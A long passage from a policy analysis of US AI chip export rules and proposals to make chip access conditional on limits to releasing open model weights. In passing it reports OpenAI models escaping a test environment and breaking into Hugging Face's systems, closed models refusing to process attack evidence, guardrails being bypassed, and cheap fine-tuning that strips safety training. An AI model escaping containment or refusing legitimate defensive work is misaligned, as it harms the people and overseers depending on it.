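A terrorist group could do the same things with a published model as with a stolen one. BIS justified its strict policy on closed weights by the danger that a single copy might leak, yet it allowed developers to publish weights for anyone to download. Under the rule, the French laboratory needed a license to place its model on one company's guarded servers in Warsaw but not to post it on the internet. If the purpose was to keep powerful weights away from dangerous people, the exemption seems to make the control symbolic.

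As of January 2025, this objection was hypothetical. No known published model had reached the threshold, so the exemption did not release anything that the control would otherwise have covered. The objection would not stay hypothetical, though, because BIS expected leading developers to train with many times more computing power by the end of the decade, and developers of open models were likely to scale up as well.

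Cost is a more durable answer. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million hours of H100 time at 40 percent of peak speed. At a rental price of two dollars an hour, that comes to

70,000,000 × $2 = $140 million.

A company that makes its money by selling access to such a model is unlikely to give it away just to avoid a license application, so the control could have worked for most closed developers. It would not have affected a company like Meta, which gave away its Llama models and earned its money from advertising, or a government-funded institute that publishes to build its country's reputation. Such developers are the most likely to publish a very powerful model, and they did not need a loophole because they intended to publish anyway.

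In the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announcement, Jake Sullivan described the rule partly as a response to circumvention by countries of concern and malicious actors, a narrower aim than keeping powerful AI away from them altogether. Controlling closed weights is still useful when other developers publish theirs, because a state that steals the best closed weights gets a model that rivals may not match for months or years, while the public gets none of the benefits of publication. BIS also hoped to slow the spread of each new generation of models so that researchers could study the risks and develop safeguards first. A control on closed weights could provide that time as long as open models were well behind, but BIS did not require someone who published a leading model to wait or to test it.

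The exemption thus made sense while the best closed models were clearly ahead. If open models had caught up, controlling closed weights would no longer have kept dangerous capabilities from anyone, and BIS would have had to either restrict publication or stop controlling closed models of similar strength. The rule's rising threshold favored loosening the control on closed models, since a powerful open release could do that without a new decision by BIS. The promise to monitor open models kept the option of restricting publication available. BIS abandoned the rule in May 2025, before it had to choose between the two.

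## Three views on tying chip access to release limits

BIS used its power over chips to control closed models trained abroad, but exempted models with published weights. It could in principle have supplied chips only to developers who accepted limits on publishing their weights. Nobody appears to have proposed exactly that for allied developers, but several people have made similar proposals, which together make a case for it. Some opponents of the idea want American chips and open models to spread as widely as possible, while others think allies already depend too much on American technology.

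Shortly before BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, described it as a compromise between keeping control of powerful AI, promoting American products and gaining leverage over other governments. Making chip access conditional on release limits would use that leverage to keep control of powerful AI. Their examples of what Washington might demand in return for chips were tariff cuts, higher military spending, divestment from China and lighter regulation of American technology companies, none of which concerns what a foreign laboratory does with its own models.

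### Using chips to make releases safer

The idea of trading chip access for AI safety rules predates the AI Diffusion Rule. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposed an agreement loosely inspired by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Member states would regulate their leading AI developers, share the benefits of AI with countries that would otherwise miss out, and use tools such as export controls to keep chips and cloud computing from states that did not comply. He wrote that the power to exclude those states "undergirds the whole agreement."

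O'Keefe suggested testing leading models for dangerous capabilities before deployment. The agreement would not cover models without such capabilities. For models that could threaten global security, members would need clear rules on whether and how developers may deploy them. Those rules could restrict publishing the weights, since that is one way to deploy a model.

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a similar scheme. An international agency would certify that a country regulates its leading developers properly, and states without a certificate "would not be allowed to import advanced chips." National regulators might eventually adopt what he called release gate regulation, in which independent testers would examine a model and the regulator could demand more tests, safeguards or training before authorizing its deployment. If the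 agency made this a requirement for certification, a country that let developers publish untested models could lose its chip supply.

Belfield chose chips because so few companies make them. He wrote that each dual-use good the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. He also assumed that the best models will keep needing more computing power, and said his proposals would be much less compelling if more efficient algorithms or advances in distributed training changed that.

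The closest legislative proposal is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026. It would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers in the United States until Congress enacts safeguards, including federal review and approval of AI products before their release. It would also require the Commerce Secretary to ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) presented the export ban as a way to stop a global race to eliminate jobs or build an AI "that destroys the planet."

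The bill does not mention open weights or define an AI product, but its approval requirement could easily cover a model that a developer wants to publish. The export ban also depends on much more than model approval. Comparable laws would have to protect workers, let communities reject data centers and deny those data centers government subsidies, so France could require approval for every model and still lose access to US chips because it had subsidized a data center. The ban would start on the day of enactment, even if the United States had not yet adopted any of these safeguards itself. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June with nine Democratic co-sponsors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Republicans control both chambers, so the bill has little chance of passing.

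Other proposals put conditions on computing power itself. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), governments would agree on common export controls and allow each buyer a quantity of chips that reflects safety as well as geopolitics and development. A draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would put every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s under monitoring. At 40 percent of peak speed, 16 H100s would need

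10^26 ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10^10 seconds,

or about 500 years, to complete a training run at the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold. Monitoring on that scale would cover far more than the few clusters able to train a leading model.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the closed-model developer Anthropic, accepts most of the premises behind a release limit but does not combine them into an argument for one. In a post on July 27, 2026, he called for keeping powerful chips from China and for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He considered open models potentially riskier, partly because "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn." He wrote that denying chips to China has the side benefit of hampering the training of models US law cannot reach. But he did not suggest using chips this way against allies, and he wrote that Anthropic had never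 advocated a ban on open-weight models.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) proposed graded openness, a release limit short of a ban, under which developers may open a model only as far as they can demonstrate safety. Most models could remain freely downloadable. If a leading model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, it might go only to researchers with verified credentials, much as medical databases restrict access to patient data. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox, a controlled environment that does not expose the weights. They accepted that some future models might be too dangerous for any degree of openness. Their proposal relies on standards and testing institutes, not on chip supply.

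Together, these ideas form an argument that none of these people has made in full. Nobody can recall published weights, so any check has to come before publication. A US law requiring such a check would not ordinarily bind a laboratory in Paris or Abu Dhabi, but the laboratory's chips are already subject to US export law, and its next ones probably will be too. BIS could therefore allow a developer to buy a large cluster on condition that it tests its most capable models before publishing them. The developer could publish a model that passed, but might share one with a dangerous capability only with vetted researchers, or keep it on its own servers until better safeguards existed. Small laboratories and ordinary models would be exempt.

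BIS could punish a broken promise only after the weights were online. The threat of refusing further chips would deter only developers who expected to need them.

Such a condition would also treat allied developers worse than American ones, because Mistral would have to pass a release test that Meta could skip. O'Keefe and Belfield wanted states to adopt common rules, and O'Keefe wanted procedures to check the "unilateral impulses" of powerful members. The United States has no mandatory release test. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 created a voluntary program in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*, the order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

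Allies could retaliate. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warned that if the United States cut off close allies' access to chips, Japan and the Netherlands might stop cooperating on controls against China. In the worst case, they might roll back their existing restrictions on chipmaking equipment, which would let Chinese chipmakers catch up quickly. A dispute over release terms would be less serious than a cutoff, but it could lead to one if an ally refused to comply.

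### Adoption as the strategic gain

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 favors both open weights and chip exports. It lets developers decide whether to publish their models and calls for the government to create a supportive environment for open models. The reasoning is that open models could become global standards in parts of business and research, which gives them geostrategic value. The plan also calls for selling the full range of American AI technology, from chips to models and applications, to countries willing to join an American AI alliance, because they may turn to rivals if the United States does not meet their demand.

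On this view, a Korean company that trains a model on Nvidia chips and publishes the weights is already doing what the United States wants. Its engineers write software for American hardware, and everyone who downloads the model needs chips to run it, often American ones. A release limit would make American chips less attractive to such a company, and a Chinese supplier could compete by offering chips without one. The adoption argument therefore counts against a release limit even if the limit would work.

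The plan does not oppose all conditions on chips. It also urges the government to press allies to adopt American export controls, with the foreign direct product rule and tariffs available if they refuse. It supports this pressure to keep technology from China, but proposes none over what allies publish.

American industry argued for open weights in a joint letter dated July 24, 2026. The 25 companies and organizations that first signed it included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and Mistral. The number of signatories roughly doubled within a day as OpenAI and Google joined, and reached 77 by July 28, ComplexDiscovery reported. A later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 200, including Amazon but not Anthropic. Cohere, Sakana AI and AI21 Labs also signed, but none of the main Korean or Gulf developers did.

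The signatories asked policymakers to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas." They also asked the government not to treat all distillation (training one model on another's outputs) as theft. They did not mention chip exports, so the letter supports only the half of the adoption argument about weights.

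They acknowledged that nobody can control published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that outsiders can find and fix flaws in an open model that they could not detect in a closed one. They had an example from that same month, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. ComplexDiscovery reported that Hugging Face used an open Chinese model to help contain the attack because leading American closed models refused to process the evidence.

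That example concerns cyberattacks, where defenders can often respond within hours. Amodei replied that biology may be different, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defense takes years. He wanted tests before release to settle such questions. The signatories also called for rigorous evaluation and for protections tied to demonstrated harms, so a company could sign the letter and still accept a test. They disagree with Amodei mainly about how strongly to presume that openness helps defenders, and perhaps about whether the tests should be compulsory.

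Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips people use to run downloaded models, while closed-model companies compete with free ones. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, say that scrutiny of open weights could become regulatory capture, with safety rules that entrench the largest companies (Axios, *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026). These financial interests are not evidence of whether a particular model is dangerous.

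The claim that open models spread American influence depends on who publishes the best ones. When the Biden administration was studying the question, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, noted that the open ecosystem was mainly in the United States and allied countries. By July 2026, the strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Advocates of adoption can answer that this makes allied open models more valuable to Washington, since users who cannot get a good model from Mistral or Meta may download a Chinese one.

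Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy objected to the export half of the argument. They wrote that if Washington removed most restrictions outside the embargoed countries, it would lose its leverage over the Gulf and other undecided states, and smuggling to China would continue. They still favored easy access to chips for close allies, and wanted to add Israel, Switzerland and the whole European Union to that group.

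### Dependence as the danger

Some advocates of exports openly hope that other countries will build less for themselves. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended giving partners access to useful AI applications, partly to reduce demand for their own leading-edge computing. A government that wants a national AI industry has reason to distrust such offers.

Allied governments have not had to respond publicly to a demand for a release limit, so their likely response has to be inferred from what they said about chips. The European Commission protested in January 2025 that the AI Diffusion Rule favored some EU member states over others. India and Israel also complained about being excluded from the close-ally group, according to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy. These governments wanted to keep buying American chips, but on better terms.

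Among laboratories, Mistral has most clearly linked open weights to independence. Özcan and colleagues reported that Mistral had reaffirmed its commitment to open models and presented them as a way for France to gain AI sovereignty through international collaboration.

Events in June 2026 showed how users can lose access to a model they have not downloaded. On June 12, the US Commerce Department barred non-US nationals from two new closed models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The department reportedly acted because someone had found a way around the safety guardrails that exposed advanced hacking abilities, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. A second letter on June 26 exempted some trusted partners and the company's foreign employees from the restriction on the more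 specialized model. The department lifted the restrictions on both models on June 30, and international users regained access to the more widely used one the next day. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach to controlling powerful AI volatile.

Critics of dependence can build a strong argument on this episode. An allied country relies on the United States for chips and, if it uses American closed models, for models too. It cannot replace the chips soon, but published weights protect it from losing the models. A release limit would extend its dependence on chips to models, because Washington would decide which weights allies may publish and therefore which ones everyone else may keep. Even a sensible limit, such as a safety test, would establish that a foreign government can decide what a French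 laboratory publishes.

However, this argument can be taken too far, because allied buyers already accept American terms about keeping chips away from China, and few governments would call those terms a loss of sovereignty. A release limit would go further because it would govern the laboratory's own product. But if France and the United States both required the same test and jointly ran the institute that performed it, France would have agreed to a common safety rule, much like those O'Keefe proposed.

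The laboratories' own position is also mixed. Mistral, Cohere and Sakana AI signed a letter about American leadership, praising open weights as a source of "American sovereignty and prosperity." They may fear restrictions on open models more than American chips, or see no advantage in criticizing their suppliers.

Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, extended the concern in *The Open-Weight Paradox* to countries that cannot train large models. He argued that open weights are one of the main ways such countries can build AI capacity, because they can run and adapt smaller models on ordinary servers. If governments restrict these models without offering an alternative, he expected people to use unapproved tools, rely more on foreign cloud companies, or turn to suppliers outside Western rules, leaving authorities less able to see what was happening.

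He also doubted that restricting publication would stop people from removing a model's safeguards. He cited an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to undo the safety training of one of its closed models with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Restricting downloads would not have prevented that. But OpenAI, unlike the publisher of an open model, could screen later customers or close the service.

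Gomes wanted to leave weights open and put safeguards into the chips. Through a process called attestation, a chip could produce a cryptographic record of what it is running. Large jobs without a valid record would face a cap on computing power. People could then download a powerful model but would find it harder to misuse it on a large scale. The scheme would take years to cover the world's chips, and it would miss models small enough for a laptop. If Washington decided which records were valid, allies would depend on American chips even more than they do now. Gomes proposed a multilateral body with functions like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

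### Four disagreements and the evidence that could settle them

The three camps disagree about whether the US government would ask for a release limit. Advocates of adoption can point to the Action Plan and Executive Order 14409, which both leave release decisions to developers. Critics of dependence can respond that the same administration cut off foreign users in June 2026, within days of the order. A release term in a chip license or a bilateral agreement would prove the critics right. Chip agreements that expressly protected publication, as the AI Diffusion Rule's guidelines for data centers did, would be some reassurance, especially if they survived a change of government. Supporters of conditions would have to stop expecting the US government to impose them if it still refused to act after someone used an allied open model in a serious attack.

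It is unclear whether US law allows a release limit. Export law generally leaves published information alone, but BIS has wide discretion over license terms. The best evidence would be a court ruling on a license condition that restricted publication, followed by a formal BIS interpretation. If a court struck the condition down, supporters of conditions would have to turn to Congress or a treaty. If a court upheld it, advocates of adoption could no longer treat the legal obstacles as a safeguard and would need new legislation. Critics of dependence have less reason to be reassured by a ruling against the condition, because BIS could still delay a laboratory's chips without stating the reason. A binding deadline for license decisions would protect them more.

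Supporters of conditions and critics of allied dependence on American chips largely agree that the chips give Washington real power over allied laboratories, but they differ on whether it should use that power. Advocates of adoption are more inclined to think that pressure would drive customers away. If an allied laboratory trained a leading model entirely on chips outside American control, a release limit would look harder to enforce and the dependence less dangerous. If a laboratory changed its release plans to secure a chip order, that would confirm Washington's power and weaken the claim that customers would leave.

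The remaining disagreement is whether a limit would matter while anyone can download Chinese weights. Amodei accepted that safety testing would have to be global to be effective, and thought China might cooperate on preventing AI-assisted biological weapons because that is in its own interest. Independent testers could give an allied model and the best Chinese open model the same dangerous tasks to measure how much risk the allied model adds, which is the marginal risk the NTIA recommended watching in 2024. If the allied model proved no more dangerous, supporters of conditions would have little reason to hold it back, but if it were clearly more dangerous, advocates of adoption would need a better argument for releasing it than the availability of Chinese models. Özcan and colleagues raised the possibility that China could also restrict its own developers. A limit on allied releases would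 then keep more capabilities out of circulation, but it would also leave countries that want independence with fewer models to download.

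## What replaced the rule, and what it asks of allied buyers

Washington's record is partial evidence of whether it would ask allied developers for release limits. Since May 2025 the US government has dropped one set of chip rules, written another and started a program to sell American AI systems abroad. Each was an opportunity to address open weights.

### The announcement of May 2025

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it would rescind it. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule while the formal repeal was pending, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

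The Commerce Department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements. It also said the rule would have damaged relations with other countries, as Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) reported. Kessler promised a strategy of sharing American AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries, but BIS gave no details of a replacement.

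Most of the complaints before the announcement were about chip supply. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, had told a Senate hearing the week before that 120 nations could no longer be sure of getting the AI they wanted from the United States. The European Commission, which had protested the rule in January, welcomed the change, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*.

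BIS kept the older controls. Exporters still needed a license to send advanced chips to China, to most of the Middle East, or to a company anywhere in the world with a Chinese parent.

### Guidance on Chinese chips and Chinese customers

Along with the announcement, BIS published guidance on three subjects: Chinese AI chips, training models for Chinese companies, and diversion.

The guidance on Chinese chips addresses an obvious way for allied developers to escape American conditions: buying from Huawei instead. BIS warned that using three of Huawei's Ascend processors, the 910B, 910C and 910D, anywhere "risks violating" US export law. It reasoned that Chinese companies had probably designed or made such chips with US technology and without the necessary license. General Prohibition 10 forbids people to buy, store, use or otherwise deal in an item if they know that someone has broken US export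 law in connection with it. Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025) notes that BIS applied this reasoning to every chip in category 3A090 from a company based in China, including chips made outside China, and to users in any country.

A laboratory in Seoul that replaced its Nvidia chips with Huawei Ascends would therefore still face a risk under US law. BIS advised anyone considering these chips to confirm with the supplier that it had all the required authorizations, which Huawei would find hard to show. The guidance did not create a new prohibition, and BIS would have to prove a violation in each case. But a company that also buys American chips has a lot to lose from a dispute with BIS, even if it might win.

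In a policy statement on training, BIS told exporters to be suspicious of data centers that train models for companies based in China or another embargoed country, because the models might serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A foreign company that trained a model for one of these customers could be added to the Entity List if the model could support those uses, and would then need a license to get American technology.

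The statement covers training "for or on behalf of" a Chinese company. A French laboratory that trains and publishes its own model ordinarily falls outside it, even if thousands of people in China download the file. BIS was concerned with Chinese companies that commission models abroad, and it did not ask allied laboratories to prevent Chinese users from obtaining the laboratories' own models.

The diversion guidance covered ways companies can keep chips from being resold or smuggled. Like the other two documents, it protected the China controls.

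### Eighteen months in the regulations

BIS announced a repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule but left the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations until November 2026. On August 7, 2026, the code still contained eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* (2026), the exception for close allies, with a certification template for the buyer to fill in. It also still contained the terms for receiving controlled model weights.

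The text had little practical effect on a laboratory in Paris, since BIS was not enforcing the worldwide license requirement that made the exception necessary. But the rule's unresolved status confused exporters about older controls that BIS meant to keep. Since November 17, 2023, companies headquartered in embargoed countries had needed licenses for advanced chips, even for their offices elsewhere. The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, into the new worldwide one, so when BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, a seller could wonder whether the older one had lapsed too.

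The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) clarified in guidance dated May 31, 2026, that Chinese companies still needed licenses, including for their operations outside China. The question had been unclear for more than a year.

### Selling American AI abroad

While the old rule went unenforced, the administration turned to promoting exports. On July 23, 2025, the same day the AI Action Plan was issued, President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which directed the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose complete packages for particular countries or regions. Each package must include chips and data center equipment, systems for preparing data, AI models, security measures, and applications for uses such as healthcare or farming. The government can support chosen packages with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help.

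The order requires companies to follow US export controls, outbound investment rules and end-user policies. It sets no condition on whether buyers publish models they train on the equipment. The United States also signed nonbinding technology agreements with Japan and South Korea in October 2025. These cover cooperation on AI exports and protecting sensitive technology, but set no limits on releasing weights.

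These programs could still affect allied developers through competition. A ministry that accepts a package that includes an American model may have less reason to pay a local laboratory for one. Because the government would be lending money as well as permitting exports, it could also attach loan terms that an export regulator might have no authority to demand, although nothing in the published order suggests that it wants release limits.

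### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the replacement on Sunday, November 15, 2026, filed it the next day and put it into effect on November 19. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule and directing BIS to issue it. WilmerHale sees this unusual wording as evidence of disagreement within the government about whether to issue the rule. Anyone trying to predict future chip export terms therefore has to consider the White House and the Treasury as well as BIS.

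The main targets are Chinese companies that cannot import advanced chips but rent them in another country. In May 2025 BIS treated some of these rentals as a warning sign. Now an exporter needs a license if it knows its chips are going to a data center that gives companies from Macau or D:5 countries access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 758 H100s or 330 of the newer B200s.

The count covers the computing power that these customers can use, not the size of the data center. A French operator with 50,000 H100s and no Chinese customers stays below the threshold. An operator cannot avoid the requirement by spreading a customer across several sites that share work over a network. Suppose a Korean cloud company rents a Chinese firm 400 H100s in Seoul and another 400 in Busan. If the sites work as one system, the total is

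800 × 15,840 ≈ 12.7 million TPP,

and new chips for those data centers need a license. If the sites are truly separate, each provides about 6.3 million and neither reaches the threshold. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they sell to Chinese customers from the rest.

WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and points out that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a company receive more than twice as much each year as a small order. It is low compared with the clusters of leading laboratories, but 758 H100s can still train a capable model. At 40 percent of peak speed, they could complete a run the size of DeepSeek's V3 in

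3.3 × 10^24 ÷ (758 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 1.1 × 10^7 seconds,

or about four months. A run of 10^26 operations would take them more than ten years.

BIS reviews applications case by case, and ordinary license exceptions do not apply. The one exclusion is for computing used only in commercial recommender systems, such as the software that ranks products in an online shop. Companies that rely on it must report to BIS. American cloud companies get no special treatment under this part of the rule.

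### Knowing the customer's customers

An exporter has to find out who will use the chips after the buyer installs them. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects exporters to obtain and keep records of how a foreign data center checks its customers, including whether people or companies from the restricted countries own or control those customers. If the data center cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows about a prohibited use, so few exporters will want to ship to it.

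The checks can also extend to non-Chinese customers, because BIS counts those that train models for a Chinese company or provide models to one. This reading raises a legal question about published weights.

For shipments without a license, the seller must warn the recipient that switching to a restricted use later would require BIS's permission. Data centers that were already providing significant computing to the restricted companies have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", according to BIS. How severe this penalty is therefore depends largely on how much the data center needs more chips.

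For an allied laboratory with its own cluster and no outside users, these checks mean answering a few questions from the supplier. They matter more to laboratories that rent out spare capacity and to the cloud companies that many smaller developers depend on. A cloud company in Seoul may ask a Korean startup about its shareholders and any Chinese clients. Holland & Knight thinks the required checks cover control as well as formal ownership, so a startup with an influential Chinese investor could face awkward questions even if its headquarters and most of its shareholders are Korean.

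### Five more countries, and room for others

The new license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies to local buyers whatever they plan to do with the chips. BIS will consider the effect on US national security and foreign policy, how well the buyer's country enforces its own export controls, and how closely that country cooperates with BIS.

Companies based in the United States and their subsidiaries are exempt in these five countries. The supplier only has to send BIS a monthly report on who bought the chips, where they went, and the number and computing power of each product. This gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. A university in Singapore needs a license to have H100s delivered, but it can probably rent the same chips from an American company's local data center without a license.

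The secretary of commerce can add a country after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security advisor, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). BIS cited diversion risk as its reason for including the first five countries. The Vanguard USA reported that the Commerce Department also said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that it might respond by restricting imports or adding companies to the Entity List.

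This power makes it easier to create the license requirement that BIS would need before it could impose a release limit on a developer in Paris or Seoul, because the administration already has a procedure and would not have to design a new worldwide scheme. Using it against France over an open-weight model would still be a large step from its stated purpose, and French officials could reasonably object that publishing a model is unrelated to smuggling chips.

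In the five countries, BIS already has the opportunity to consider a developer's release plans. An official could try to do so for a Singaporean developer, for example, under the broad standard of "national security and foreign policy." But the factors BIS spelled out concern the country's enforcement record, not the models its laboratories train.

### What BIS removed and what it kept

The repeal removed the country tiers, the caps, the exceptions for close allies and small orders, and the universal and national authorizations for validated data centers. It also removed ECCN 4E091, the control on closed model weights, and the foreign direct product rule that had extended it to models trained abroad. A French laboratory can now send the weights of a large closed model to a customer in Warsaw or Abu Dhabi without seeking BIS's permission under that control.

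BIS kept an older, general program for validated end users, so it can still approve some buyers in advance. Most importantly for allied countries, BIS also kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for chips. National Law Review says a foreign-made chip covered by that rule remains covered after someone builds it into a foreign-made board or server.

A new provision affects companies that design alternatives to Nvidia's chips. Factories now need a license to ship certain powerful chips to any destination if BIS has neither approved nor authorized the chips' designer. Only designers based in Taiwan or two groups of favored countries can qualify as authorized, and Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli designers that lack approval. A country that wants to escape US control by designing its own AI chip may therefore need US permission to have it manufactured.

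The repeal also removed an exemption that open-weight developers might miss. It stated that the guidelines for validated data centers could not prevent anyone from intentionally publishing model weights, and it was the clearest protection for publication in any US chip rule. BIS removed it together with the duties it limited, so nobody needs it now, but keeping it in the regulations would have made it harder for a future negotiator to ask for a limit on releasing weights.

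### Where the developers' home countries stand

The table compares the AI Diffusion Rule as written with the legal position since November 19, 2026, for a local company that wants H100s for its own use and has no parent in a restricted country.

| Country and example | Under the January 2025 rule | Now |
|---|---|---|
| France (Mistral AI) | No license after a one-time certification | No license |
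| South Korea (LG, Naver) | No license after a one-time certification | No license |
| Canada (Cohere) | No license after a one-time certification | No license |
| Switzerland (Apertus) | License above about 1,700 H100s a year; country cap | No license |
| Singapore (national AI program) | License above about 1,700 H100s a year; country cap | License, decided case by case |
| UAE (Technology Innovation Institute) | License above about 1,700 H100s a year; country cap | License, approval presumed; approved recipients exempt |
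| Saudi Arabia (Humain) | License above about 1,700 H100s a year; country cap | License |

Switzerland gained the most, because the institutes behind Apertus went from a shared national cap to no license requirement. For a small laboratory in Singapore, the current rule is in one way stricter than the abandoned January 2025 rule, which would have let it buy 1,700 H100s a year without a license. Today even a modest order generally needs one. A very large Singaporean buyer may be better off, because there is no longer a fixed national cap.

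Law firms disagree on whether the UAE's license requirement is new. Holland & Knight lists it among the new ones, while WilmerHale and Greenberg Traurig name only the other five countries. The requirement dates from October 2023, when BIS extended its chip controls to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, as Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) explained.

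The confusion probably comes from a change in July 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) moved the UAE out of Country Groups D:3 and D:4 and into the more favored group A:5. The general license requirement covers groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 but excludes any country that is also in A:5 or A:6, so the move alone would have lifted the requirement for the UAE. BIS kept it in place through a separate provision, with an exemption for approved recipients, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026). The November rule preserved that arrangement, as Legal 500 notes, so an Emirati buyer that needed a license in October still needed one in December.

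Most of the main allied developers need no license to buy chips for their own use, because they are in the countries at the top of the table or in Japan, which is treated the same way. Developers in Singapore and the Gulf generally need a license.

The published rules do not require buyers in either group to limit the release of model weights. Summaries by WilmerHale, Morrison Foerster and Holland & Knight describe duties about ownership, resale, remote access and record-keeping, but no provision on publishing weights. The evidence so far suggests that Washington has used its control over chips in allied countries to keep computing power from China. Individual licenses could have different terms, but BIS rarely discloses them.

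The rule could also still change, since BIS is accepting public comments until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster advises industry to consider commenting on the 12 million threshold and on how BIS adds up linked data centers. It also describes predictions of intense oversight by Congress, which is concerned about chips reaching China. That pressure could bring more countries under the license requirement for reasons unrelated to open weights, and BIS would then review chip orders from more of the laboratories that publish such weights.

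## The chip deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have had to bargain with the US government for American chips, which a laboratory in Paris or Seoul can buy without such negotiations. Since 2023 the two countries' leading AI companies have turned away from Chinese suppliers, and their governments have promised huge investments in the United States. Developers in both countries also publish open-weight models, so the deals are the best evidence so far of what the US government asks for when it can withhold chips.

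### How G42 dropped its Chinese suppliers

G42 is the UAE's leading AI company, whose businesses include data centers, spacecraft and a national genomics project. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. American lawmakers feared that G42's dealings with China would expose US technology. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on the company.

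By then G42 had begun to move from Chinese partners to American ones. It cut its business ties with Chinese firms in November 2023, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). It also told US lawmakers that it would stop buying Chinese equipment and sell its holdings in Chinese companies. Its promise to drop Huawei cleared the way for Microsoft's investment in the company, according to the Bloomberg report in NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*.

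Microsoft announced in April 2024 that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 and that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board (Associated Press, *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42*, Fortune, 2024). The investment came with a contract, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, the agreement is between Microsoft and G42, though Microsoft (2024) wrote that they had consulted both governments closely. The companies promised to follow US and international rules on trade, security, responsible AI and business integrity. Smith said the next month that Microsoft could seek financial penalties from G42 through arbitration in London. The companies have not published the full agreement, so it is unclear whether "responsible AI" covers decisions about releasing models.

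Lim (2024) reported in *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment* that US officials welcomed Microsoft's deal with G42 because it displaced Huawei. In return, the Biden administration licensed G42 to buy Nvidia chips. According to Semafor, G42 built its data centers in the UAE entirely with Western hardware. It encrypts the computing equipment and keeps it physically separate from the security cameras and cooling systems, so that someone who hacks a camera cannot reach the servers.

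### The agreements of May 2025

President Trump visited Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE in the same week that BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. His administration planned to replace fixed national caps with agreements negotiated country by country, according to Capacity Media's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware*. Within hours, Nvidia and AMD announced large sales to Saudi Arabia.

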